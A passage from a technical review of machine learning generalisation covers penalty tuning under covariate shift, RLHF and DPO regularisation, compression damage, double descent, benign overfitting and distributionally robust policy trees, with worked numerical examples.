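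The obvious remedy is to tune the penalty on the new population, but this usually requires labelled data from it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) compares the two ways of tuning and finds that when the penalty is tuned to the new inputs, test error behaves much as it does without a shift. Importance-weighted cross-validation can approximate this tuning without new labels if the developer can estimate the density ratio.

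Tuning can also hold out whole sources of data to imitate a change of population. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that kept the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores and then chose the one that did best and most consistently on held-out sources. Across 14 new target domains, accuracy was on average only 0.097 percentage points higher than with ordinary validation, and it was lower in nine of them. The 95% interval ran from −0.69 to 0.96 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

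### Penalties on reward models and policies

A reward model can need a penalty even when raters agree. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, so no finite gap is optimal without a penalty. Adding half the squared gap to the total loss makes the optimal gap finite. With three unanimous comparisons, the gap is 0.88 and the predicted preference is 71%. With 100, the gap is 3.36 and the predicted preference is 97%. The reward model therefore predicts weaker preferences on rare kinds of question, even if people's preferences there are just as strong.

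Training a policy with RLHF usually involves another penalty, which holds the policy near a reference, typically the model as it was before this stage. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, classes this as KL-regularised control. For a given prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the learned reward of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With two possible answers, this adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$ to the reference's log-odds.

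Suppose the reference gives the better answer 10% of the time and the learned reward gap is 2 in that answer's favour. The trained policy gives it 45% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but only 15% with $\beta = 4$. In return, the stronger penalty reduces the variance that reward errors cause in the log-odds by a factor of 16. Developers commonly use one $\beta$ for all prompts, although the reward model is more accurate on some than on others. A value that suits the training prompts on average may be too low for a new population of prompts if the reward model is noisier there, or too high if it is more accurate.

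### What compressed models get wrong

Developers also shrink models, mainly to save memory and computation. Pruning removes parameters, quantisation stores them with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. As with a penalty, developers accept some error because it looks small on average.

An early study found that this error can be spread unevenly across classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested them on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the parameters lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. Eight-bit quantisation produced 119 to 144,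 depending on the method. Some of the classes in these counts are false positives, since a 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance.

The images whose most common prediction changed after pruning were already difficult. Unpruned networks classified 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. People who inspected a sample judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20%, compared with 9% of the others, so part of the apparent damage from pruning may reflect bad labels.

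In language models, the damage depends heavily on the task. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared compression methods on more than 40 datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the compressed versions kept these percentages of the original scores:

| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 100 | 90 | 81 |
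| Pruning half the parameters (Wanda) | 84 | 68 | 40 |
| Distillation into fewer layers (Minitron-Depth) | 92 | 66 | 47 |
| Distillation into narrower layers (Minitron-Width) | 95 | 65 | 61 |

The knowledge scores are inflated because the tests are multiple-choice. On MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, pruning lowered accuracy from 61% to 41%. The pruned model kept two-thirds of its score but only 43% of its margin over guessing. The test format does not explain the whole gap between knowledge and reasoning scores, though. The distilled model with fewer layers scored almost as well as the original on MMLU, yet its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77% to 30%. Von Rad and colleagues improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms by using reasoning examples to choose which parameters to remove. Making this choice with unsuitable data creates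 the same problem as tuning a penalty on the wrong population.

Quantising small models sometimes reduces accuracy most on rare inputs. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 quantised models to define 429 rare words. Quantising a one-billion-parameter Granite model to about 2.6 bits per parameter reduced the share it defined correctly from 84% to 48%, although it could still use 89% of the words in a sentence when asked. Its accuracy on common words fell by only 12% in relative terms, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell significantly more on rare words than on common ones in six of the eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Most models above 3 billion parameters lost little accuracy, and a standard four-bit format caused no significant loss in any model with at least a billion.

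Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern for facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked about well-known and obscure subjects. The models remained most accurate on well-known subjects, but in most settings they lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those subjects. These models are larger than the ones in which Singh and colleagues found severe damage, and the popularity of a subject differs from the frequency of a word. The few obscure questions a model answers correctly may also be the easily guessed ones, which compression would affect less. Whatever the explanation, the rarity of an input is not a reliable guide to whether compression will damage the answer.

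Quantisation is most likely to change a reward model's choice when the decision is close. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, applied four kinds of four-bit quantisation to six reward models from one family and compared their choices on 2,985 pairs of answers. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the choices changed. In one billion-parameter model, accuracy moved only from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 choices became wrong and 59 became right. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found similar cancellation in tests of social bias, where up to 21% of responses could flip without a significant change in the overall score.

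Shewale and colleagues treat quantisation as random noise in the reward gap. If $m$ is the original gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance that a choice flips is about $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 31% for a gap of half a standard deviation and 2% for a gap of two. The formula somewhat overstated the number of flips in these models, but at least 89% of flips occurred at gaps below two standard deviations. With one common quantisation method, about 25% of the smallest model's comparisons had gaps this small, compared with 7% of the largest model's.

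A reward model that looks unchanged on easy comparisons can therefore change many more decisions if the comparisons in deployment are harder. In the billion-parameter model, flip rates reached 12–13% on deliberately misleading pairs but stayed in the low single digits on easy chat. The practical effect depends on how developers use the scores. When quantised models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, they chose a different solution for 15–66% of the problems, but the final answer changed for only 3–10%.

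## Overfitting in neural networks

Large neural networks often reach zero training error and still predict well on new inputs similar to their training data. Statisticians long expected a model's error on new data to follow a U-shaped curve as the model class grows, falling as bias shrinks and then rising as variance increases. By that reasoning, a model that fits its training data perfectly should usually predict badly.

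### The peak where a model can just fit its data

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve of test error against model size past what they call the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits every training example. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, leaving its first layer random. Test error followed the usual U as they added features, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier did no better than guessing. With still more features, the error fell a second time, to below the bottom of the U, which is why the pattern is called double descent.

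Fitting one parameter to one example shows why test error peaks when a model has as many parameters as examples. Suppose the true rule is $y = x$ and the only example has $x = 0.1$, with noise of 0.5 in the output. A line through the origin must have a slope of 6 to fit it, so the prediction at $x = 1$ is off by 5. A larger model with as many parameters as examples makes a similar error along whichever combination of inputs varies least in the sample. A model with many more parameters than examples can fit the noise using small coefficients on many inputs.

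For linear regression with $n$ examples and $p$ independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, the squared error due to noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p > n+1.$$

The second formula assumes that training produces the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the error is as follows.

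| Parameters | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | infinite | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

These figures leave out bias. If all 1,000 inputs mattered equally, 100 examples would not be enough to learn the rule, and the total error would stay high. The second descent therefore also depends on whether a preference for small coefficients suits the problem. Belkin and colleagues argue that it often does, because small coefficients tend to give smooth functions. They fitted ten points exactly with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The larger model gave a visibly smoother curve.

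Misspecification can produce the peak even when the outcomes contain no noise. If the true rule uses inputs that the linear model above lacks, their effect on the output acts as noise, and the threshold magnifies it in the same way. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun et al., 2019) suggests that this also happens in deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one fit to the data exists, so forcing the model to match labels it cannot represent well distorts its predictions everywhere.

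"Deep Double Descent" found that test error peaks in image classifiers and translation models when they are just large enough to fit their training data. The peak was most pronounced when some training labels had been replaced with random ones. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during training, as a large network went from partly fitting the data to fitting it completely. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the model size needed to fit the larger dataset was closer to their own.

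Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance by training copies of a network on separate halves of an image dataset. Bias fell steadily as the networks grew wider, while variance rose and then fell. Bias was usually much larger than variance, so total error kept falling. The peak in variance became large enough to produce double descent only when they added label noise.

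When the networks were tested under covariate shift, on images altered by blur, weather effects and other corruptions, both bias and variance grew, but bias accounted for most of the increase in error. Averaging many such networks reduces variance, so it would have removed only a small part of that increase.

### Doubts about double descent

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that phenomena such as double descent are neither new nor special to deep networks. Wilson traces double descent back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model. A degree-150 polynomial whose higher powers are penalised more heavily can also fit pure noise exactly and still describe simple data sensibly. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, which keeps the model class large but makes training favour its simpler members.

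An older type of guarantee makes the argument precise. Give every candidate function $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ before looking at the data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the training error. The number of functions in the class does not appear. With 50,000 examples, a function with a prior probability of $2^{-5000}$, or roughly one that 5,000 bits can describe, has an error at most 19 percentage points above its training error. The guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution, however, so a simple function that fits perfectly may still fail after a shift.

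Double descent may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because early stopping and other regularisation remove the peak. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) did not find it either, but its experiments could easily have missed it because they recorded the best validation loss reached so far, which hides the peak, and tested sizes far enough apart to skip a narrow one. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) does find a sharp peak in its model and attributes it to fitting without a ridge penalty.

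### Benign overfitting after a shift

Overfitting is benign when a model fits the noise in its training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. In linear models, this happens when inputs vary widely in a few directions and only slightly in a great many others. The model then learns the pattern along the first few directions and fits the noise along the rest.

Suppose there are 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1, and 10,000 minor directions with a variance of 0.01 each. The smallest coefficients that absorb the noise have an average square of about 1/10,000. On new inputs from the same population, they add a squared error of about

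$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.01,$$

which is 1% of the noise variance. If the variance in every minor direction rises to 1 in deployment, the added error becomes 1, a hundred times as large. If only one direction changes, its own contribution also rises a hundredfold, but the total barely moves from 0.01.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove more generally that each direction's contribution to the variance grows in proportion to the ratio of its deployment variance to its training variance. This growth can be far smaller than a bound based on the density ratio would suggest. For normally distributed inputs, raising the variance from 0.01 to 1 makes the largest density ratio infinite, but the error here grows only a hundredfold because the model is linear.

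A shift can also reduce the error. Blurring an image removes fine detail, which shrinks the minor directions, while adding random noise enlarges them. In Mallinar and colleagues' tests on real images, blur improved the predictions of linear models that fitted their training data exactly, and noise made them worse. Fully connected neural networks behaved similarly when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. That condition matters because earlier experiments had found overfitting is often not benign in networks with fewer input dimensions.

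The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues requires the training and deployment inputs to vary along the same directions. Tang and colleagues drop this requirement and show that overfitting stays benign if the total variance in the minor directions is similar or smaller in deployment, however it is distributed among them. If it is much larger, the excess error of ridge regression may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, achieves $1/n$ if the true pattern lies mainly in the major directions. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the excess error would be 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Reweighting the training examples would not help, because it does not change a model that already fits them all exactly.

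Both analyses assume that the true rule is linear, so the model class is well-specified. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) combines a misspecified target with a distribution shift, in a setting where inputs vary far more in one direction than in the rest. Overfitting can then become catastrophic, particularly if the target's dependence on the dominant direction also changes. Such a change goes beyond covariate shift.

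### Overfitting to the actions that were tried

A policy trained on past decisions can overfit in a way that ordinary prediction models cannot, because each record shows the outcome of only one action. For example, the record of a sepsis patient who received corticosteroids doesn't include what would have happened without them.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, compare two ways to learn from such records. Policy-based learning searches directly for the policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward,

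$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the action tried in case $x_i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $p_i$ is the probability with which the earlier decision-maker chose it. Value-based learning first fits a model that predicts the reward of every action, then picks the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose drug A gives every patient a reward of 0.9, drug B gives 0.6, and doctors chose between them by tossing a coin. Both rewards are positive, so $\hat V$ is highest when the policy gives each patient the drug that the coin selected. A policy flexible enough to treat every patient separately will therefore give half the patients the worse drug, for an average loss of 0.15 compared with always giving A. A small policy class that had to treat everyone alike would choose A, because the coin tosses would average out.

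Value-based learning avoids the problem because a reward of 0.9 is the right prediction for drug A whichever drug a particular patient received. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call such an objective action-stable, meaning that one set of predictions is optimal for every possible draw of the actions. Policy-based learning would also be stable if the designer first subtracted 0.75 from every reward, making A's rewards positive and B's negative. But this requires a number that separates the best action's reward from all the others in every case, and finding one is generally as hard as predicting the rewards.

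Three theorems support this comparison. In each case, let every action have had a probability of at least $\tau$ in the records.

- For value-based learning, the shortfall from the best policy is at most $2/\sqrt{\tau}$ times the root-mean-square error of the reward predictions. Any guarantee for overparameterised regression therefore carries over to the policy.
- For policy-based learning with two actions and a fully flexible class, the average shortfall on the training cases is at least $\tau$ times the expected reward gap, counting only cases where the objective is unstable. In the drug example this is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, exactly the loss above.
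- For a policy that copies the nearest training case, there are problems with noiseless rewards where the shortfall approaches half the reward range even with unlimited data. The same policy becomes optimal if the records show the outcome of every action.

The authors could not prove a similar lower bound for neural networks on new cases, but they conjecture that one exists. Their experiments support this conjecture. On synthetic data with two actions and 100 training cases, they redrew the recorded actions 20 times. Policy-based networks changed greatly between draws, while value-based networks hardly changed. They also measured how much reward each method lost because the records showed only one outcome per case. This loss was essentially zero for value-based learning.

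A second experiment used the ten possible labels of an image as actions, with a higher reward for the correct one. Policy-based learning did badly when a correct label earned 1.1 and a wrong one 0.1, because every recorded action then appeared worth repeating. Changing the rewards to 0.9 and −0.1 removed the instability. Value-based learning did best when the recorded actions were uniformly random, and about as well as policy-based learning with the changed rewards when they were more skewed.

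The advantage of value-based learning may reverse when the model class is small and misspecified, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge. The standard guarantee for a small policy class is that learning finds nearly the best policy in that class, even if the class excludes the ideal one. The corresponding guarantee for value-based learning assumes that the class contains the true reward function. Moving from a flexible policy to a flexible reward predictor therefore avoids one risk, but making the predictor too simple to represent the true reward function introduces another.

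### Models that differ only after a shift

Several models may fit the training data equally well, with no way to tell from that data which will work elsewhere. Suppose two test results, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the training hospital, and the correct prediction is $x_1$. Every rule of the form $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$ then predicts perfectly on both training and held-out data from that hospital. If the two results vary independently with variance 1 in a new hospital, the mean squared error is $2(1-w)^2$, which is 0 for $w = 1$, 0.5 for $w = 0.5$ and 2 for $w = 0$.

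*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar held-out performance. The model class may contain the true function, and the procedure may sometimes find it, but which model training returns can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

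Underspecification differs from a case where the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict cancer in the training images, so the most accurate model on those images had to use them. Retraining with another seed is unlikely to remove that fault, whereas when the problem is underspecified, it can produce a model that behaves quite differently.

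D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Within each application, the models differed only in choices like the random seed. After confirming that the models performed equally well on held-out data, they applied stress tests, which included measuring accuracy separately for different groups, testing on shifted data, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the output changed when it should not. They found differences between the models in every application.

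A developer can use the same procedure on a reward model, for instance by padding an answer with repetition and comparing the scores from models trained with different seeds. Disagreement shows that the training data do not determine how to score the padded answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained the same way can share errors. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, most of the damage from corrupted images was shared across models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise notes that high accuracy on familiar preference pairs does not ensure that a reward model will work well in use, and that ensembles leave some of its blind spots in place.

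### Memorising rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that fitting a single odd example, which looks like clear overfitting, may be necessary for the best accuracy. A training procedure memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label when trained with the example but probably would not when trained without it. Such memorisation matters when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together common.

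Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, and 1,000 rare conditions each account for one patient in 10,000, or 10% of patients in all. About 37% of those conditions will appear exactly once in the records. If a patient's condition determines the right treatment and common cases give no clue to it, a model that does not memorise single examples will get these conditions wrong, which affects about 3.7% of new patients. If the rare conditions come to make up 50% of patients at another hospital, the figure rises to 18%. A further 37% of the conditions never appear in the records, so memorisation cannot help with them.

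Mislabelled records and rare cases are statistically indistinguishable during training, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation. Memorising isolated examples helps only if their labels are right more often than a guess based on common cases would be. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

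### Small sets of human preferences

Preference data are expensive to collect, and *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) treats a moderately small number of comparisons as normal for training a reward model. Many comparisons have only one label, although people would often disagree about them.

DPO is especially sensitive to this. Its strength parameter $\beta$ is often set near 0.1. Let $k$ be the factor by which training multiplies the odds of giving the preferred answer instead of the rejected one. DPO then predicts that people prefer the first answer with probability

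$$\frac{1}{1 + k^{-\beta}}.$$

If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the correct factor is about 4,800. But when only one vote is recorded, the recorded preference is 100%, so no finite factor is optimal, as with an unpenalised reward gap. Even a predicted preference of 99% needs a factor of about $10^{20}$. The recorded vote also has a 30% chance of coming from the minority, and training then pushes the policy just as hard towards the answer that most people like less. In practice, early stopping and the influence of other examples limit the change.

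Recent papers on DPO treat overfitting as a familiar problem. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how incorrect or inconsistent labels can lead a model to overfit and do worse on validation data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which they agree, so a chance pattern in one part is less likely to determine the result.

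*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) estimates a range of plausible reward differences for each comparison and trains the policy against the worst case in that range. Its guarantee assumes that the preference model is correctly specified. The method reduces overfitting but can cause some underfitting, because it can leave a bias that remains no matter how many unlabelled prompts the developer adds during policy training.

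Reward models can overfit even with millions of comparisons. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. Cohere therefore made only one pass through about 4 million lower-quality examples, then trained on about 350,000 better ones with a much lower learning rate. Nakkiran and colleagues found that longer training could eventually repair overfitting in image classifiers, but developers of reward models cannot count on this.

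A reward model that fits its training comparisons well may still have learned little about the answers it will later score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them all on the same set of new pairs. Good accuracy required both large gaps between the learned rewards and training comparisons that connected to those in the test set. If a dataset compares jokes only with jokes and proofs only with proofs, adding 10 to the score of every joke leaves the model's fit unchanged, so the data don't determine how a joke should rank against a proof.

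## Policies kept simple so that people can read them

Organisations often choose a model class they know is too small so that people can read, check and apply the policy. To decide whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a blood thinner, cardiologists add up a few points, such as one for high blood pressure, one for diabetes and two for an earlier stroke. American lenders who refuse an application must give the applicant the main reasons, which are easy to find on a scorecard. A welfare office may have to defend its rules in court, and its staff may have to apply them by hand.

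Budgets and fairness requirements also narrow the class of allowed policies (Athey and Wager, 2017, *Efficient Policy Learning*). Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, gives the example of a policy that should ignore a person's ethnicity, even though the analyst needs it to estimate the effects of past treatments. Learning a policy from a small class can also take less data.

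To get a policy that people can read, the designer usually accepts some approximation error. A score card that adds points gives diabetes the same weight regardless of the patient's other characteristics, so it cannot represent the correct treatment rule for a drug that helps diabetics under 60 and non-diabetics over 60 but harms everyone else.

### Fitting a policy tree

A policy tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about a person and assigns an action at the end of each branch. To fit one, an analyst needs to estimate how much each person in the records would gain from treatment, although each record shows only one outcome. Athey and Wager's approach starts from a score for each person, which Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, writes as

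$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat m(X_i,1) - \hat m(X_i,0) + \frac{W_i - \hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i,W_i)\big).$$

Here $W_i$ is 1 if person $i$ received the treatment and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is the outcome, $\hat m$ predicts the outcome with or without treatment, and $\hat e$ is the estimated probability of treatment. Suppose $\hat m$ predicts an outcome of 5 with treatment and 4 without, and doctors treat half of such patients. A treated patient whose outcome was 7 gets a score of $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. An untreated patient whose outcome was 3 gets $1 + (-2)\times(-1) = 3$.

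Individual scores are noisy, but their average is right if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, provided that the records include every trait that influenced both treatment and outcome. Statisticians call such scores doubly robust. This property protects against errors in one of the two estimates, but the average may still be wrong for a different population.

The analyst then looks for the tree $\pi$ that maximises the average of $(2\pi(X_i)-1)\,\hat\Gamma_i$, where $\pi(X_i)$ is 1 if the tree treats person $i$ and 0 otherwise. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) explains that policy trees use an exhaustive search for the best whole tree, which takes more computation than growing an ordinary decision tree greedily, one split at a time.

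The difference between greedy and exhaustive search matters when a treatment helps younger women and older men and harms everyone else. If the four groups are equally large and the effects equal in size, splitting on sex or age alone leaves an average effect of zero on both sides of the split. A greedy search that looks only one split ahead therefore finds no gain from either, while an exhaustive search over trees with two levels of splits finds the rule that treats only the two groups that benefit.

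Later work has extended the method. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) covers choices among several treatments. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) uses mixed-integer optimisation, which can build budget and fairness limits into the search. It reports results up to three times better than those of earlier tree methods in some experiments. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) adds limits on the share of people treated and applies its trees in medicine, epidemiology and business.

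A developer who already has a good neural policy can also train a decision tree to copy it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), lets the current tree act, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fits a new tree to the enlarged dataset. Situations count for more when the network predicts a large difference in future reward between the best and worst actions, and a situation where it predicts the same reward for every action has no influence on the tree.

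### A rule that must treat everyone or no one

Suppose a treatment helps each person in group A by 2 and harms each person in group B by 3, but the only permitted rules are to treat everyone or to treat no one. If group B makes up a share $p$ of the population, the average benefit of treating everyone is $2(1-p) - 3p = 2 - 5p$.

| Share of group B | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Treat group A only (not permitted) |
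|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | −1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best permitted rule switches at 40%, although nobody's response to the treatment has changed. A tree allowed one split on group membership would treat only group A, which is the best rule at every value of $p$.

Suppose the designer fits the rule where group B is 20% of the population and deploys it where group B is 60%. The rule's shortfall relative to treating only group A rises from 0.6 to 1.8. It triples because all the error is in group B, which has a density ratio of 3. Switching to the best permitted rule for the new population would recover 1.0 of the 1.8, and the remaining 0.8 is due to the restriction.

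Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about trees and linear policies in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*. They distinguish this problem from the more familiar one, in which a subgroup is too rare in the old data for anyone to learn its best treatment. More data would solve the familiar problem, but when a designer restricts the policy class, the best permitted policy can change with the population even if every subgroup was well represented in the old data.

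The remedy requires no new outcome data if the new clinic knows who its patients are. In the example, the clinic only has to count them to calculate $2 - 5p$. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, develop this for realistic data, combining full records from the old population with only the characteristics of people in the new one. Their estimate of a policy's value is unbiased if the outcome predictions are right, or if both the treatment probabilities and the estimated differences between the populations are right. The method then picks the best permitted policy for the new population. They call the remaining error, 0.8 in the example, the systematic error of a limited policy class.

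### Planning for the worst nearby population

Often the designer does not know what the new population will look like. Blanchet and colleagues therefore choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across all populations within a KL divergence of $\delta$ from the training population. This approach is called distributionally robust policy learning.

Searching every possible population directly would be hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent form with a single unknown number $\alpha$:

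$$\min_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_P\big[Y(\pi(X))\big] = \max_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\big] - \alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

$P_0$ is the training population and $Y(\pi(X))$ is the outcome under the policy. The right-hand side can be estimated from training data alone, and Newton's method solves it quickly. In the worst population, each case has a weight proportional to $e^{-Y/\alpha}$, so bad outcomes become more common. To learn a policy, the algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current $\alpha$ and updating $\alpha$ for that policy. It may stop at a local optimum.

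The treat-everyone-or-no-one example shows how this works when group B is 20% of the training population and untreated people have an outcome of zero.

| Permitted distance $\delta$ | Worst share of group B | Worst-case value of treating everyone | Robust choice | Its value if nothing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 | Everyone | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 33.5% | 0.32 | Everyone | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 48.3% | −0.41 | No one | 0 |
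| 0.4 | 61.0% | −1.05 | No one | 0 |

The choice switches at a $\delta$ of about 0.105. Above that value, the designer gives up a benefit of 1 per person if the population stays the same, and avoids a loss of 1 per person if group B grows to 60%. Blanchet and colleagues compare the sacrifice to an insurance premium. They suggest setting a limit on the fall in guaranteed value and choosing the largest $\delta$ that stays within it. The actual sacrifice can be smaller than this limit. At $\delta = 0.05$ the guaranteed value falls by 0.68, but the policy has not changed, so the designer gives up nothing if the population stays the same.

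How the designer measures value can reverse the robust choice. Mandal's objective gives a policy credit for withholding a harmful treatment and penalises it for withholding a helpful one. This ranks policies exactly as before in a fixed population, but it changes the worst-case ranking because treating no one scores worst in a population with almost no members of group B. At $\delta = 0.2$, treating no one has a worst-case score of −1.98, against −0.41 for treating everyone, so the robust choice is to treat everyone.

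### What the Michigan voting data showed

Blanchet and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment with 180,002 Michigan voters before the August 2006 primary election. The experimenters had sent each household either no letter or one of four letters, chosen at random. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest listed the neighbours' voting records and said that the neighbours would learn who voted. The reward was 1 for voting, minus a cost that rose from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest one.

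They held out each of 101 cities in turn and fitted small decision trees to the rest.

| Tree | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 |
| Robust, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 |
| Robust, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 |
| Robust, $\delta = 0.4$ | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 |

The robust trees did better in the worst cities, and their average reward was similar to the standard tree's 0.039. To find a sensible $\delta$, Blanchet and colleagues repeatedly split the cities into groups and estimated the distance between the groups. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

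Part of the improvement may come from how they scored the trees. They used the same kind of estimate as policy-based learning, which counts only the voters who happened to get the action the tree would choose. Each of these voters has a weight of 9 for any letter and 1.8 for no letter. In a city with 200 voters, the standard error would be about 0.10 for a policy that always sends a letter and 0.04 for one that never does. At $\delta = 0.4$ the paper's example tree sends almost nobody a letter, so its scores would vary less between cities even if it were no more reliable.

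The cities differed both in who lived there and in how people responded to the letters. The robust method allows for both changes, which makes it more cautious than covariate shift alone requires. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) considers only changes in the inputs, again for a restricted class of rules.

Mandal's experiment, which uses small trees on simulated data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, goes further from covariate shift by changing who benefits most. The programme helps better-educated people more in the three training counties and less-educated people more in the three test counties. One robust version clearly beat the standard tree in two of the three test counties, Alameda and Butte. The paper also proves that robust policies can be learned faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, but the proof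 assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy. A designer who has restricted the class for readability usually cannot rely on that assumption.

### Changing the training population on purpose

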